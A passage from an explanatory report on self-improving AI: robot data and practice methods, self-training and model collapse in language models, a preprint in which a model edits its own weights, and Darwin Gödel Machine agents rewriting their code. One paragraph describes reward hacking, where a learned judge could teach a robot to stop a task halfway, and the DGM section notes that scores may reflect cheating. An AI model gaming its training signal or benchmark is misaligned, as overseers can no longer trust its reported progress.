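Grasping is harder to simulate. Goldberg explains that it depends on small, changing contacts between surfaces, on how materials deform, and on friction from bumps too small to see. A simulator that gets these slightly wrong can still produce a convincing video, but an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. When a robot trained in simulation moves to a real kitchen, what it learned about the order of steps or the rough path of the arm should therefore transfer better than what it learned about grip.

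The benefit of simulated data for real robot hands is poorly measured. Lin and colleagues included 45 hours of simulated data in their 523-hour main dataset, but simulation was not among the five kinds of extra data they compared. Success in a simulator can also be a poor guide to success outside it. LingBot-VLA succeeded 88.56% of the time on a simulated benchmark and 16.87% on a real-world one. The two benchmarks used different tasks, so the gap also reflects differences in difficulty.

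### Pictures and text from the web

Web data teaches a model about objects and words, but it does not measurably improve the model's skill at tasks it has practised. It also preserves what the model already knows. Lin and colleagues found that training only on robot data damaged the vision-language model at the core of their policies, and that continuing to train on pictures and text prevented this.

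Their best policy was trained on their main robot dataset plus web data, captions for robot and human videos, and 1,150 hours of recordings from other types of robot. It succeeded in 72.6% of attempts at unfamiliar simulated tasks, a reported 36.4% improvement over the same policy trained on the main dataset alone. After 200 demonstrations of each of three long real-world jobs, it completed 90.2% of the work on average. The policy trained without the extra data often failed at precise movements such as fitting a cap on a bottle. Web pictures alone are unlikely to have taught that skill, and the recordings from other robots may explain much of the improvement.

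### Is volume the main problem?

Leading researchers formally debated this question at a robotics conference in Atlanta in May 2025, and Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) published the debate as *Data will solve robotics and automation*. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* quotes the view that "we'll probably need both data and models", though which should come first is still unsettled. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, a commentary on the debate, leans towards data and adds that access to data is changing the field whichever side is right.

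Goldberg is often on the engineering side, but he accepts that models trained on enough data will eventually win. He disagrees about how to get there. He wants companies to combine learned models with older methods, such as explicit geometry and motion planning, so that robots become reliable enough to sell and can then collect data as they work. Ambi's parcel-sorting machines gathered 22 years of data in four years, far more than the largest teleoperation dataset in his own calculation. But all of that data is about parcels, and a general-purpose robot needs variety. Generalist, which says robotics is "no longer limited by data", also reports that quality and diversity matter more than volume.

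The objection about touch is harder to answer by collecting more hours of data. *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026) discusses friction and touch among other difficulties. If a robot drops cups because it can't feel them slipping, a million hours of ordinary video won't help, since the video doesn't record forces. Xiaomi's results suggest that data without an explicit record of touch can help more than this implies. The gains from pretraining were largest on tasks with a lot of contact, and success at putting away shoes rose from zero to 75%. But shoes tolerate imprecise handling, so an egg or a loose screw would be a better test.

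There is also good evidence that better methods can replace some of the data. The mirrored training scenes described earlier made a robot arm far more successful at new positions without extra demonstrations. On RoboDojo, the model that Ma and colleagues trained on 50,000 hours of human video scored 19.00, while GPT-6 Astra scored 28.97. But Astra did best where little dexterity was needed, so the result doesn't show that robots can do without recordings of movement. Robots may also produce more of their own data by practising.

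How long the shortage lasts depends heavily on how much each doubling of the data raises the success rate. In the real-robot test by Ma and colleagues, the total amount of data grew about fourfold and success rose by 10.5 points, or roughly 5 points per doubling. At that rate, getting from 30.5% to 90% would take nearly 12 more doublings, or about 190 million hours. That is more than 20,000 years of experience, within a factor of five of Goldberg's figure. If better methods and more varied recordings raised the gain to 10 points per doubling, about 3.7 million hours would be enough, and Generalist could collect them in seven years at its 2025 rate. Both estimates rely on extending a line through only two measurements, and on the assumption that an hour of human video is equal to an hour of robot data, which is probably false.

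## Can robots improve from their own practice?

Recordings of a robot at work show its own mistakes, which teleoperators' recordings rarely do. Engineers have used such recordings to make robots faster and more reliable at folding laundry, making coffee and driving screws. In the best-documented cases, the measured gains were in the tasks the robots had practised, and people stayed nearby to judge the results and put objects back in place.

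### Why copying people is not enough

*Failing Forward* (Zheng, Marri and colleagues, 2026) points out that the training data for VLAs consists mostly of successes recorded by teleoperators in confined settings. The data shows how to put a cup on a shelf, but rarely what to do after knocking the cup over. Small errors that pull an imitating robot away from its demonstrations therefore tend to grow. According to Physical Intelligence's post *π\*0.6* (2025), this is why such robots are hard to make reliable.

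A simple model shows how quickly this gets out of hand. Suppose that at each step the robot has a probability ε of leaving the situations it knows, and that every later step is then wrong. Over *T* steps, the expected number of wrong steps is roughly

$$\frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2}.$$

With ε at 1 in 10,000 and 1,500 steps (30 seconds at fifty commands a second), this gives about 110 wrong steps. Better demonstrations might cut ε to a tenth of that value, which would still leave about 11. A robot that could recover at once would average only ε*T* = 0.15 wrong steps, even with the original ε.

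To learn to recover from mistakes, a robot needs training data from the situations it gets itself into. Simply copying its own attempts would teach it to repeat its mistakes. Expert corrections help, but experts don't notice every error in time, and correcting errors does little to make the robot faster.

Reinforcement learning can use the outcome of each attempt to improve a robot's behavior, if it can identify which movements caused that outcome. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a portafilter, the handled metal basket that holds the coffee in an espresso machine. If the robot grips it at a bad angle, the attempt fails later, when the basket won't fit into the machine. A method that attributed the failure to the last movement would correct the insertion rather than the grip.

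### How RECAP works

Physical Intelligence introduced its RECAP method in November 2025 in *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025). The method starts with a VLA trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, fine-tunes it on demonstrations of one task, and then puts it through a cycle of practice and retraining.

The robot first attempts the task many times, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure. During some attempts, an expert watches and takes over when needed.

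Next, a second network, called the value function, learns to estimate how far the robot is from finishing. Each step subtracts one point, and a failed attempt ends with a large extra penalty. The value *V* of a situation is therefore minus the number of steps left if the attempt will succeed, and a large negative number if it will fail.

The value function then allows a score for each movement, its advantage:

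$$A(o_t, a_t) = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t).$$

Here $o_t$ is what the robot observes at step *t*, $a_t$ is what it does, and $r_{t'}$ is the reward at each of the next *N* steps, normally −1. Suppose the value is −1,000 just before the robot grips the portafilter. Fifty steps later, after a good grip, it is −900. The advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50, because the robot got 100 steps closer to the end in only 50. After a crooked grip, the value might be −1,100 instead. The advantage would then be −150, which marks the grip as the mistake even though the attempt fails later.

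Finally, Amin and colleagues retrain the VLA on all the data, good and bad. They add the text "Advantage: positive" to movements that score above a threshold for the task and "Advantage: negative" to the rest. They always label expert corrections as positive. When the robot performs a task, its prompt includes the positive label. The quality labels in π0.7 serve the same purpose, but they come from people scoring episodes rather than a network scoring individual movements.

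Keeping bad attempts in the training data seems to help. An older method that gives poor movements little weight produced a much slower robot when trained on the same laundry data. Zheng and colleagues use failures more directly, training one action generator on successes and another on failures, then steering the robot away from movements the second would generate. They report higher success rates than existing vision-language-action models. The failures come from the robot's own attempts, so nobody has to invent categories of error.

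In each round of RECAP, Amin and colleagues retrain the original pretrained model on the accumulated data rather than continuing from the latest policy, because this prevented drift. The learning procedure also stays the same, so RECAP is a form of self-iteration but is not recursive.

### How much the robots gained

Amin and colleagues found that practice more than doubled successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry. They measured the varied laundry task on button-up shirts. Practice also roughly halved the failure rate. Final success rates were above 90% on every task except the varied laundry.

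Most of this gain probably came from speed. If the failure rate fell from 20% to 10%, for example, the success rate rose from 80% to 90%, or by one eighth. To double its successes per hour, the robot would also have to make about 1.8 times as many attempts per hour. The company also claims in its post that the success rate for espresso more than doubled. That doesn't fit with halved failures in this example, since doubling the success rate to 90% would mean cutting failures from 55% to 10%.

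Two experiments tracked the gains over successive rounds. For T-shirts and shorts, the robots practiced for two rounds, each with 300 attempts on four robots, and learned without expert corrections. The success rate passed 90% after the first round, and throughput rose by 50% overall. For cardboard boxes, each round used 600 attempts without corrections and 360 with them. Throughput fell after the first round but reached twice its earlier level after the second. Two rounds are too few to tell whether the gains would have continued, and the success rate on the T-shirts had little room to rise.

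RECAP can also fix a specific mistake. The robot often folded an orange T-shirt with the collar facing down when the shirt started in a certain position. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, again without corrections, it folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time.

The trained robots also ran for long periods, including 13 hours of making espresso and more than two hours of folding unfamiliar clothes in a new home. The folding skill therefore carried over to new conditions, but Amin and colleagues did not test whether practising folding made a robot any better at working with boxes or making coffee.

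### Faster practice for the last millimetre

RECAP needs hundreds of attempts before each retraining, and it retrains a model with billions of parameters. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence published a quicker method for the few seconds of a task that need the most precision. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) leaves the large model unchanged during practice and trains two small networks alongside it.

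Before practice begins, an added network compresses the large model's internal results into one short list of numbers, the RL token. It learns to do this by having to reconstruct the original results from the token, so it can't discard much that matters. One of the small networks, the critic, then estimates how promising a movement is. The other, the actor, takes the movement *ã* that the large model proposes and edits it into a movement *a*. Training adjusts the actor to maximise

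$$Q(x, a) - \beta \lVert a - \tilde{a} \rVert^2,$$

where *x* combines the RL token with the robot's joint or hand positions, and *Q* is the critic's estimate. The second term penalises large edits, and β sets how heavily. When Xu and colleagues set β to zero, performance dropped more than with any other change they tried, because the actor then had to search through every possible movement. They also hide the large model's proposal from the actor some of the time, since otherwise it may simply copy it.

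Xu and colleagues tested the method on driving a small screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in a charger and an Ethernet cable. They collected 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations for each task. The robot then practised for 400 to 1,000 attempts, which produced between 15 minutes and 5 hours of data. On the hardest part of driving the screw, the success rate rose from 20% to 65%. They scored the hardest part of each task over 50 attempts, so this rise is much too large to be luck. On the easier tasks the robot was already reliable, and it mainly got faster, by up to a factor of three.

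Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) reports that practice cut a robot's median time to insert an Ethernet cable from 228 steps to 66, or from about 4.6 seconds to 1.3 at fifty steps a second. Human teleoperators took a median of 146 steps, or about 2.9 seconds. The robot also found a technique that was not in the demonstrations, so it could not have learned it by imitation. If the plug didn't go in at once, the robot kept pressing and wiggled it slightly, while the original model backed off and tried again. This is good evidence that practice can make a robot outperform its teachers, at least at a movement that lasts a few seconds.

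The robot performed worse when it had to do the whole task, because it made errors in picking up and positioning the parts before the practised phase began. Even then, practice helped with both the screw and the zip tie.

### Letting the robot keep score

Google DeepMind's *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (2025) describes a way for robots to practise with less human involvement. The first stage fine-tunes a model on demonstrations to imitate the movements and to predict how many steps remain until the task is done. In the second stage, a fleet of robots practises, and the predicted number of remaining steps is the training signal, so engineers don't have to write a separate reward for every task.

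The paper reports that training on demonstrations and then practice needed much less data than training on demonstrations alone, and that pretraining on web data was a key reason. It also reports that the robots acquired new skills with minimal human supervision. Physical Intelligence claims less for RECAP, where demonstrations define a new behaviour and practice perfects it. But the tasks in the paper were simpler, and easier to restart after a failure than making espresso. Amin and colleagues describe the tasks in this project and a similar one as moving a bowl, unfolding a mat and pushing objects on a table.

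Reward hacking is a risk because the network that judges each attempt also supplies the training signal. If it mistakes a half-unfolded mat for a fully unfolded one, practice will teach the robot to stop halfway. Someone outside the training loop has to check at least a sample of the attempts to catch such errors.

### Football in simulation

Football largely avoids the problem of judging success, because a goal is easy to detect. In September 2026 the robotics company Skild AI announced that its S1 model had learned to play on a Unitree G1 humanoid. According to Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI's S1 Learns Soccer* (2026), Skild claims more than 140 years of simulated play in Nvidia's Isaac Sim software. If 10,000 matches ran at once at normal speed, 140 years would take about five days, but Skild has not said how many matches ran in parallel or how long training took.

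The robot first practised football drills, such as kicking and dribbling at different speeds, each with its own reward and a recording of human movement as a reference. It then played against recent versions of itself, with scoring goals as its only objective. Its opponents improved as it did, so the matches stayed difficult without anyone having to design harder exercises. Skild reports that the robot learned to shield the ball, tackle and get up after a fall, and that early signs of passing appeared in games with four players.

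This is the clearest case of practice continuing without people, though only within the simulator. It resembles AlphaGo Zero, except that the robot also learned from human movement. Skild says the policy can play against people and other robots in the real world, but it has not yet published how it transferred the policy to hardware. The announcement gives no evidence that football made S1 better at the commercial tasks Skild sells it for. Self-play would also be hard to apply directly to those tasks, since folding a shirt, for example, has no opponent or score.

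### Resets, judges and breakages

A simulator can put the ball back on the centre spot instantly, but a real robot's scene has to be physically reset after each attempt, and resets can take longer than the practice. Physical Intelligence's Ethernet experiment produced 15 minutes of robot data in two hours, and the rest of the time went to resets and other overhead. Adding robots would multiply the data, but also the number of scenes to restore. A language model can write the training code, as in the experiments by Berman and colleagues, but a person or a machine still has to unplug the cable before the robot can practise inserting it again.

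Assembling boxes is slower. At five minutes each, the 960 attempts in one round would take 80 hours of robot time, and every attempt must start with a flat sheet of cardboard. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that RECAP relies on people for resets, success labels and corrections. They suggest that a high-level policy could plan the resets, so that the robot would learn to undo its own work. A robot could plausibly remove a plug or unfold a T-shirt, but it couldn't undo a coffee spill.

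Judging success also takes work when quality matters. For RECAP, people rated each attempt on several aspects of quality, and Amin and colleagues combined the ratings into a single label. In the faster method, a person labelled the attempts, could step in with corrections, and decided during training when the small networks should take over. After training, the large model can learn to make that last decision. Practice is much easier for a language model working on mathematics problems, because software can check its answers and present the next problem immediately.

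Practice also causes wear, and a robot has to make mistakes to learn from them. RECAP explores little, relying on random variation in the policy's movements and on people's corrections to find new solutions. The faster method penalises movements that stray far from the large model's proposal. Limiting exploration in these ways makes practice more efficient and presumably spares some equipment, but it also means the robot must be fairly competent before practice can help.

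### Does practice at one task help or harm others?

Fine-tuning a network on one task can make it worse at others. The faster method avoids this by keeping the large model's weights fixed while the robot practises. Learning to drive screws therefore can't make the model worse at folding towels or better at any other task. RECAP changes the weights and produces a separate specialist for each task. If a specialist got worse at other tasks, that would matter little in a factory that only builds boxes but a great deal in a home.

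The best evidence that one model can combine such gains is that π0.7, which learned partly from recordings of the RECAP specialists, roughly matched them on the tasks they had practised. Physical Intelligence had to gather the recordings and train a new model; the robots did not pass their skills to one another. The result also doesn't show that practising those tasks helps with new ones.

Learning after deployment has so far worked in a similar way. Physical Intelligence found that its model made 42% fewer repeated missed grasps and needed 50% fewer human interventions per load of laundry when its pretraining included data from Weave, a company that ships robots to customers. Since October 2026, customers in a test programme have also been able to upload their own data and fine-tune Physical Intelligence's models for their robots. These robots can improve after delivery, but only when someone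 decides to retrain them.

To improve without such decisions, a robot would have to notice its failures, choose what to practise and check that the new version was better. Feng and colleagues describe a more ambitious system that would also redesign its own model and change its body. They write that no existing system achieves this, and they consider changes to a model's own design the least mature part.

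A fairly inexpensive test could check claims of learning after deployment, such as the one the Chinese company AGIBOT makes for its GO-3 model of November 2026. The company would freeze one copy of the model on the day of delivery and let another learn on the job for a month. Outsiders would then compare the two on the practised tasks and on some that neither had practised, and count the hours of human help the second copy had needed.

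## Can a model improve its own answers or weights?

In the simplest form of self-iteration, a language model criticises and revises its own draft. Jie Huang and colleagues tested this in 2023 on maths and common-sense questions. When the models had no outside information about whether their first answer was right, reviewing it usually left accuracy about the same or lowered it. Some earlier papers had reported gains, but their experimenters had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, which is impossible when the answer is unknown.

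A review can lower accuracy even if the model fixes wrong answers more readily than it spoils right ones. Let *p* be the share of first answers that are right, *f* the share of wrong answers that the review fixes, and *b* the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy changes by

$$(1-p)f - pb.$$

If 80% of a model's first answers are right, and its review fixes 20% of the wrong ones but spoils 6% of the right ones, accuracy falls by 0.8 percentage points. If 95% of first answers are right, the review improves accuracy only if the share of wrong answers it fixes is more than 19 times the share of right answers it spoils.

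Developers have since moved the outside feedback into training. The blogger 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026) describes in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* how reinforcement learning with checkable rewards became more important with the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Software compares a maths answer with the known one, or runs a program through tests, and training reinforces the reasoning that led to a pass. Models trained this way write out long reasoning before they answer, and often go back over earlier steps. They can then do the same on problems whose answers nobody has checked. The 2023 result is therefore weak evidence about current reasoning models.

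A different problem is that some of these models don't stop. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, tested Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, on 256 maths problems with a limit of 16,384 tokens per answer. It got 61.7% right and ran out of tokens on 35.2%, so about 95% of the answers it finished were right. On three easy problems, the model reached the correct result early, then kept repeating that it was about to write it down.

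The problem is much worse in the smallest model in the family, Qwen3.5-0.8B. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, found that it finished reasoning on only one or two of 500 problems within 4,096 tokens. At that limit, it scored 15.4% with its reasoning mode on and 41.0% with it off. These are fairly small open models, so the results don't show how often the largest models get stuck.

### Why the verifier matters

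A verifier can help where a second look by the same model does not, because it can bring in information that the model lacks. Suppose a model solves a certain problem in 20% of its attempts. The chance that ten attempts include at least one right answer is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89.$$

Something still has to pick out the right answer. Suppose a verifier passes every right answer and one wrong answer in ten. On any attempt, the chance of a right answer that passes is 0.2, and the chance of a wrong answer that passes is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The first accepted answer is therefore right with probability

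$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.08} \approx 0.71.$$

Allowing a hundred attempts would not raise this figure. It would only make it more likely that the verifier accepts something. A stricter verifier does help, and matters most on hard problems:

| Share of attempts that are right | Verifier passes 10% of wrong answers | Verifier passes 1% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 20% | 71% | 96% |
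| 2% | 17% | 67% |

A verifier that works well on problems the model can usually solve may thus be nearly useless on problems the model rarely solves, which are the ones it would need to learn from to improve further. The table also assumes that the verifier's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. If a model judges its own work, the misconception that produced a wrong answer may also make that answer look right.

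This is a large part of why self-improvement has advanced furthest in maths and programming, where answers can often be checked easily and fairly strictly. Even there, the check may cover only part of what matters. A program can pass its tests and still fail on an input that no test covers, and a wrong argument can lead to the right answer.

### Training on one's own output

A verifier can also select material for training. In STaR, an early example from 2022, a model trains on its own worked solutions that reach the right answer. People still supply the problems and the correct answers. Problems that the model never solves add nothing to its training, so progress tends to stop when the remaining problems are too hard for it. STaR partly addresses this by showing the model the right answer to a failed problem and asking for reasoning that leads to it.

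SEAL, a 2025 method from MIT, also lets the model determine how it is trained. Given a new passage, the model writes a "self-edit", which contains training examples based on the passage and may include settings such as the number of training passes. An inner loop fine-tunes the model on the self-edit. An outer loop tests the fine-tuned model and uses reinforcement learning to favour the kinds of self-edit that led to good scores.

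According to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, accuracy on questions about new passages rose from 32.7% to 47.0% after two rounds of the outer loop. On a set of abstract puzzles, the success rate of a model with one billion weights rose from 20% to 72.5%. The model's own study material worked better than material written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model at the time.

SEAL comes closer to recursion than STaR because its outer loop makes the model better at writing its own training material. But as the model learns from one passage after another, each change to its weights can damage what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Every trial of a self-edit also requires a separate round of fine-tuning and testing. The SEAL paper suggests keeping most facts in a searchable external store and changing the weights only for lessons that should have a lasting effect on the model's behaviour.

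R-Zero, also from 2025, removes the human problem set. It alternately trains two copies of one model, a challenger that writes problems and a solver that answers them. The challenger's reward is highest when the solver succeeds in about half of its attempts. Training favours the solver's better attempts over its worse ones, which is impossible if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. If each attempt scores 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, the variance of the scores is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at *p* = 0.5.

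R-Zero raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score by 6.49 points on maths benchmarks and 7.54 points on general reasoning. After a few rounds, the quality of the training answers fell and so did performance.

The design helps explain the decline. Nobody supplies the right answers to the new problems, so R-Zero treats the solver's most common answer as correct. If the solver always gives either the right answer or one particular wrong one, and is right 60% of the time, a majority of eleven attempts will be right about 75% of the time. If it is right 40% of the time, the majority will be right only about 25% of the time, and training will usually reinforce the mistake. The challenger is rewarded for finding problems close to the point where the majority answer changes from usually right to usually wrong.

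Absolute Zero, a related method, also has the model write its own problems, but it checks both the problems and the answers by running code. This limits it to problems that code can check, but it does not accept a wrong answer just because the model gives it often.

### Does self-training teach anything new?

A higher score does not always mean that a model has learned to solve new kinds of problems. Syed's experiment, which resembles STaR, illustrates this. A Qwen model with 873 million weights answered each of 7,498 training problems four times with its reasoning mode off. Syed kept up to two correct answers per problem and rewrote them as finished reasoning. Training on these examples changed only 140 weights but raised accuracy in reasoning mode from 15.4% to 39.0%. With 1,398 adjustable weights, 50 examples were enough to reach about 40%.

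But the model already scored 41.0% with reasoning off. Training had mostly taught it to finish its reasoning, so the score now reflected an ability it already had. The most extensive edit did improve somewhat on that ability, scoring 48.0% when Syed allowed 8,192 tokens. The training also helped on another set of maths problems but not on programming, where the edited model finished its reasoning less often than before.

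### Model collapse

Training on generated text can also make a model's output less varied. Suppose one document in a hundred in the original data mentions some rare fact, and each new model learns only from 100 documents written by the previous one. Even if the first model reproduces the original frequencies perfectly, the chance that its 100 documents never mention the fact is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

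If the text a model generates leaves out a fact, a model trained only on that text can't learn it, and neither can later models trained the same way. Larger training sets also contain rarer facts, which can be lost in the same way. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described this process, which they called model collapse, in *Nature* in 2024. Rare material disappears first, and after enough generations of models the text becomes repetitive or meaningless.

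The result depends on replacing the old data with new output at each generation. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed, also in 2024, that errors stay bounded if developers keep the original data and add generated text to it. In the example, the document with the rare fact remains in the pool, so later models can learn the fact from it directly instead of from a previous model's output.

A verifier also helps, because an answer that has passed an outside check contains information that the model's unfiltered output does not. But filtering can also reduce variety. If a model solves easy problems 90% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, an equal number of attempts at each will leave 18 easy examples for every hard one. Limiting the number of examples per problem, as Syed does with a limit of two, reduces the imbalance.

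Developers can therefore avoid collapse by keeping human data, checking what they add and preserving hard cases. R-Zero's decline shows that wrong answers can also harm training, even without any loss of variety.

### A model that edits its own weights

In all of these methods, the model supplies the examples and a standard training procedure changes the weights. Fan and colleagues left out the training procedure. They gave Qwen3.5-27B its graded answers to practice problems and a Python session in which it could read and replace its own weights. It could run itself up to 20 times per session, to compare an edited copy with the original on practice problems or to inspect its internal results. The software blocked every form of gradient training.

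One of the tools they provided changes a weight matrix *W* according to

$$W' = W - \alpha\,uu^{\mathsf T}W.$$

Here *u* is a unit vector giving a direction in the model's internal results, and α sets the strength of the edit. The edit multiplies the part of the matrix's output that lies along *u* by 1 − α and leaves the rest unchanged. In an early session, the model averaged its internal results over 20 answers that had finished and over 20 that had run out of tokens, then used the direction from one average to the other as *u*. It removed 5% of that direction in one layer (α = 0.05). Accuracy on 490 held-out problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%, which is barely distinguishable from chance.

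Fan and colleagues then ran eight sessions with an extra safeguard. Before the model submitted an edit, their software tested it on 256 reserved practice problems, and the model saw the result. It withdrew in five of the eight sessions, three times because none of its edits had survived its own tests and twice because the reserved problems showed almost no gain. It submitted these three edits:

| Session | Edit | Gain on reserved problems | Gain on held-out problems |
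|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One setting raised by 3.0 in 7 layers | 2.5 points | 0.5 points (not significant) |
| 2 | One direction reversed and amplified in layer 63 | 6.6 points | 4.0 points |
| 8 | The same setting as in session 1 raised by 0.5 in 48 layers | 2.5 points | 6.6 points |

The edit from session 8 brought accuracy to 63.8%. The gains from sessions 2 and 8 are far too large to be luck, given eight answers to each problem. The time-step bias, the setting in sessions 1 and 8, affects how quickly a layer's running memory fades. Fewer answers ran out of tokens after the edit, so faster fading may help the model leave a loop, but this is only a guess.

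Scores on the reserved problems did not reliably show how good an edit was. The edits from sessions 1 and 8 each gained 2.5 points, but one was nearly worthless and the other was the best of all the edits. Part of the reason may be that the check on the reserved problems allowed 4,096 tokens per answer, while the final test allowed four times as many. The check did stop the model from submitting two edits that probably did nothing.

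### Did the gains build up?

Accounts of the preprint disagree on whether the model kept improving from round to round. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026) describes improvement over eight consecutive rounds, and the preprint's abstract similarly says that the model's accuracy "only rises" over eight sessions. But the Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) points out that each gain is measured against the original model.

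According to the appendix, every session started from the original weights and differed only in the random seed for the model's replies, so session 8 did not build on session 2. The line in the preprint rises because it shows the accuracy of the most recently submitted edit, and the three submitted edits happened to arrive in order from least to most accurate. Three different results arrive in rising order by chance one time in six.

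The eight sessions were therefore separate attempts at a single round of improvement. Fan and colleagues list a session run by an already edited model as future work. To test recursion, one could run eight more sessions with the model edited in session 8 and eight more with the original model, then compare how often each produced a worthwhile edit. A model that finishes more of its maths answers is not necessarily better at editing weights.

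### Do only larger models manage it?

The smaller Qwen models all failed. The 2-billion-weight model got errors in nine in ten of its attempts to run code, and it wrote that it was "a text model without actual neural network weights". The 4-billion-weight model added random noise to its weights, solved nothing in any of its 17 tests, and withdrew its edits only at the end. The 9-billion-weight model submitted its edit, and its accuracy fell from 47.5% to zero.

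Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. The smaller models' failures are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because each of those models had only one complete session on its own weights. The sessions also weren't equally easy, since only the largest model had some in which answers were limited to 4,096 tokens, which made tests run much faster. In its one reported session at the smaller models' token limit, the largest model also decided to withdraw its edit. It still behaved much more sensibly than they did, since it measured its internal results before changing anything and took its tests into account.

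A second task compares model sizes more fairly. Fan and colleagues made a copy of each model and overwrote eight rows of one weight matrix with strong noise, after which the copy solved no problems. The undamaged model then had to repair the copy, and was told only that some values were corrupt. The copies repaired by the three smaller models still solved no problems.

The 27-billion-weight model found that one matrix in the damaged copy contained a weight 1,397 times as large as the matrix's median. It capped extreme values in that matrix and 19 others, which brought the copy to 33.0% on held-out problems, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged original. Capping only the corrupt matrix would have brought the copy to 55.0%, so capping the other 19 lowered the score. The debugging was useful, but an engineer looking for outliers would probably have found the same matrix, and the model did its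 reasoning with undamaged weights.

### When one model edits another

The preprint followed a blog post of 2 November 2026 by Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT, describing how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B. Astra could run the small model 50 times on practice problems but could not use gradients. It traced the endless reasoning to one direction and changed 131,072 weights in two layers, or 0.016% of the total. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of answers that hit the 32,768-token limit fell from 93% to 33%.

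Syed found that Astra's edit uses the same formula as the tool in the 27-billion-weight model's sessions, with α = 6, so it reverses the chosen direction and makes it five times as strong. The edit from session 2 of the preprint works much the same way, with α = 5.

Astra did not change, so the post is not an example of self-improvement. It is better evidence that editing weights by reasoning can work than the preprint is, because outsiders have tested it. Syed re-ran the edited model that the MIT group published and measured 52.1%. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) gave the same small model to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which raised its score from 6.7% to 58.1% with 50 runs. The Rio Times had found no independent replication of the preprint's self-editing result by 26 November.

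| What changed the weights | Model changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 6.7% | 58.1% |
| Gradient training on the model's own answers (Syed) | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 15.4% | 39.0% to 45.5% |
| The model itself (Fan and colleagues) | Qwen3.5-27B | 57.2% | 63.8% |

The last row uses different problems, and Syed's figures were measured with a limit of 4,096 tokens, so the sizes of the gains are not directly comparable. Under the MIT group's own conditions, Syed's gradient-trained edits scored about 46%, about six points below Astra's. Training them took less than ten minutes on one chip, after about an hour generating the full set of examples. Astra's method was slower, but its edit had a different effect from the gradient-trained ones. When Syed added a gradient-trained edit to it at half strength,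 accuracy reached 62.2%, well above either edit alone.

Kundu's controls show that an effective edit can be simple. Claude changed only the last stage of the network, making the choice of the next word more random and adjusting how likely the model was to write "Wait" or end its reasoning. The extra randomness alone produced roughly a third of the gain, bringing accuracy to about 21%. A user could get a similar effect by changing a setting instead of the weights. Fan and colleagues had ruled out edits of this kind, which makes their smaller gain more interesting.

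Astra and Claude also tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely gets stuck in loops, but neither succeeded. The large gains so far have come in models where one fault spoiled many answers. Once such a fault is fixed, further improvement will require fixing harder problems.

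## Can a system improve its own code?

An agent's scaffold is ordinary code, so a model that can program can rewrite it without changing its own weights. *Gödel Machines*, a 2003 paper by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, described a program that could rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the change would help.

The machine starts with a set of axioms. According to *2006* (2007), Schmidhuber's essay on the history and future of AI, they describe the hardware, the machine's own software, what is known about its environment, and a utility function, which is a formula for how well the machine is doing. A proof searcher then works through possible proofs until one shows that switching to some new program *p* would be worthwhile:

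$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{switch to } p \text{ now}] > \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{keep searching}].$$

Here *U* is utility, and $\mathbb{E}$ is its expected value. The right-hand side includes any better rewrite the machine might find later, so a rewrite that passes is the best available choice, not just an improvement on the old code. The machine may even replace its proof searcher if it can prove that doing so helps.

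The guarantee depends on the axioms, and nobody can write adequate ones for a modern agent. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent, an apparently useful change that may confuse the agent in some setups. Proving that the tool helps would require a theory of how a network with billions of weights responds to it, and no such theory exists. Practical systems therefore make the change, run the new version on a benchmark and keep it if it scores well. However, a good score may reflect luck, cheating or a benchmark that is too narrow.

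### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) starts with one simple coding agent, made up of a language model with frozen weights and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each experiment, the DGM produced 80 new agents, one at a time or a few in parallel.

It keeps an archive of the working agents so far, including those with poor scores. To choose a parent, it favours agents that score well and have few children. In simplified form, the chance of choosing agent *i* is proportional to

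$$\frac{s_i}{1+n_i},$$

where $s_i$ is its score and $n_i$ the number of its working children. An agent that scores 40% and has three children gets a weight of 0.1, while one that scores 30% and has none gets 0.3. The weaker agent is then three times as likely to become the next parent.

The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes one new feature. It receives that proposal as a programming task and writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks, and more if it looks promising. It enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, whatever its score. Keeping weak agents makes sense because some changes help only after another change. For example, a search tool that returns far more text might hurt performance at first but help once a later version can summarise the text.

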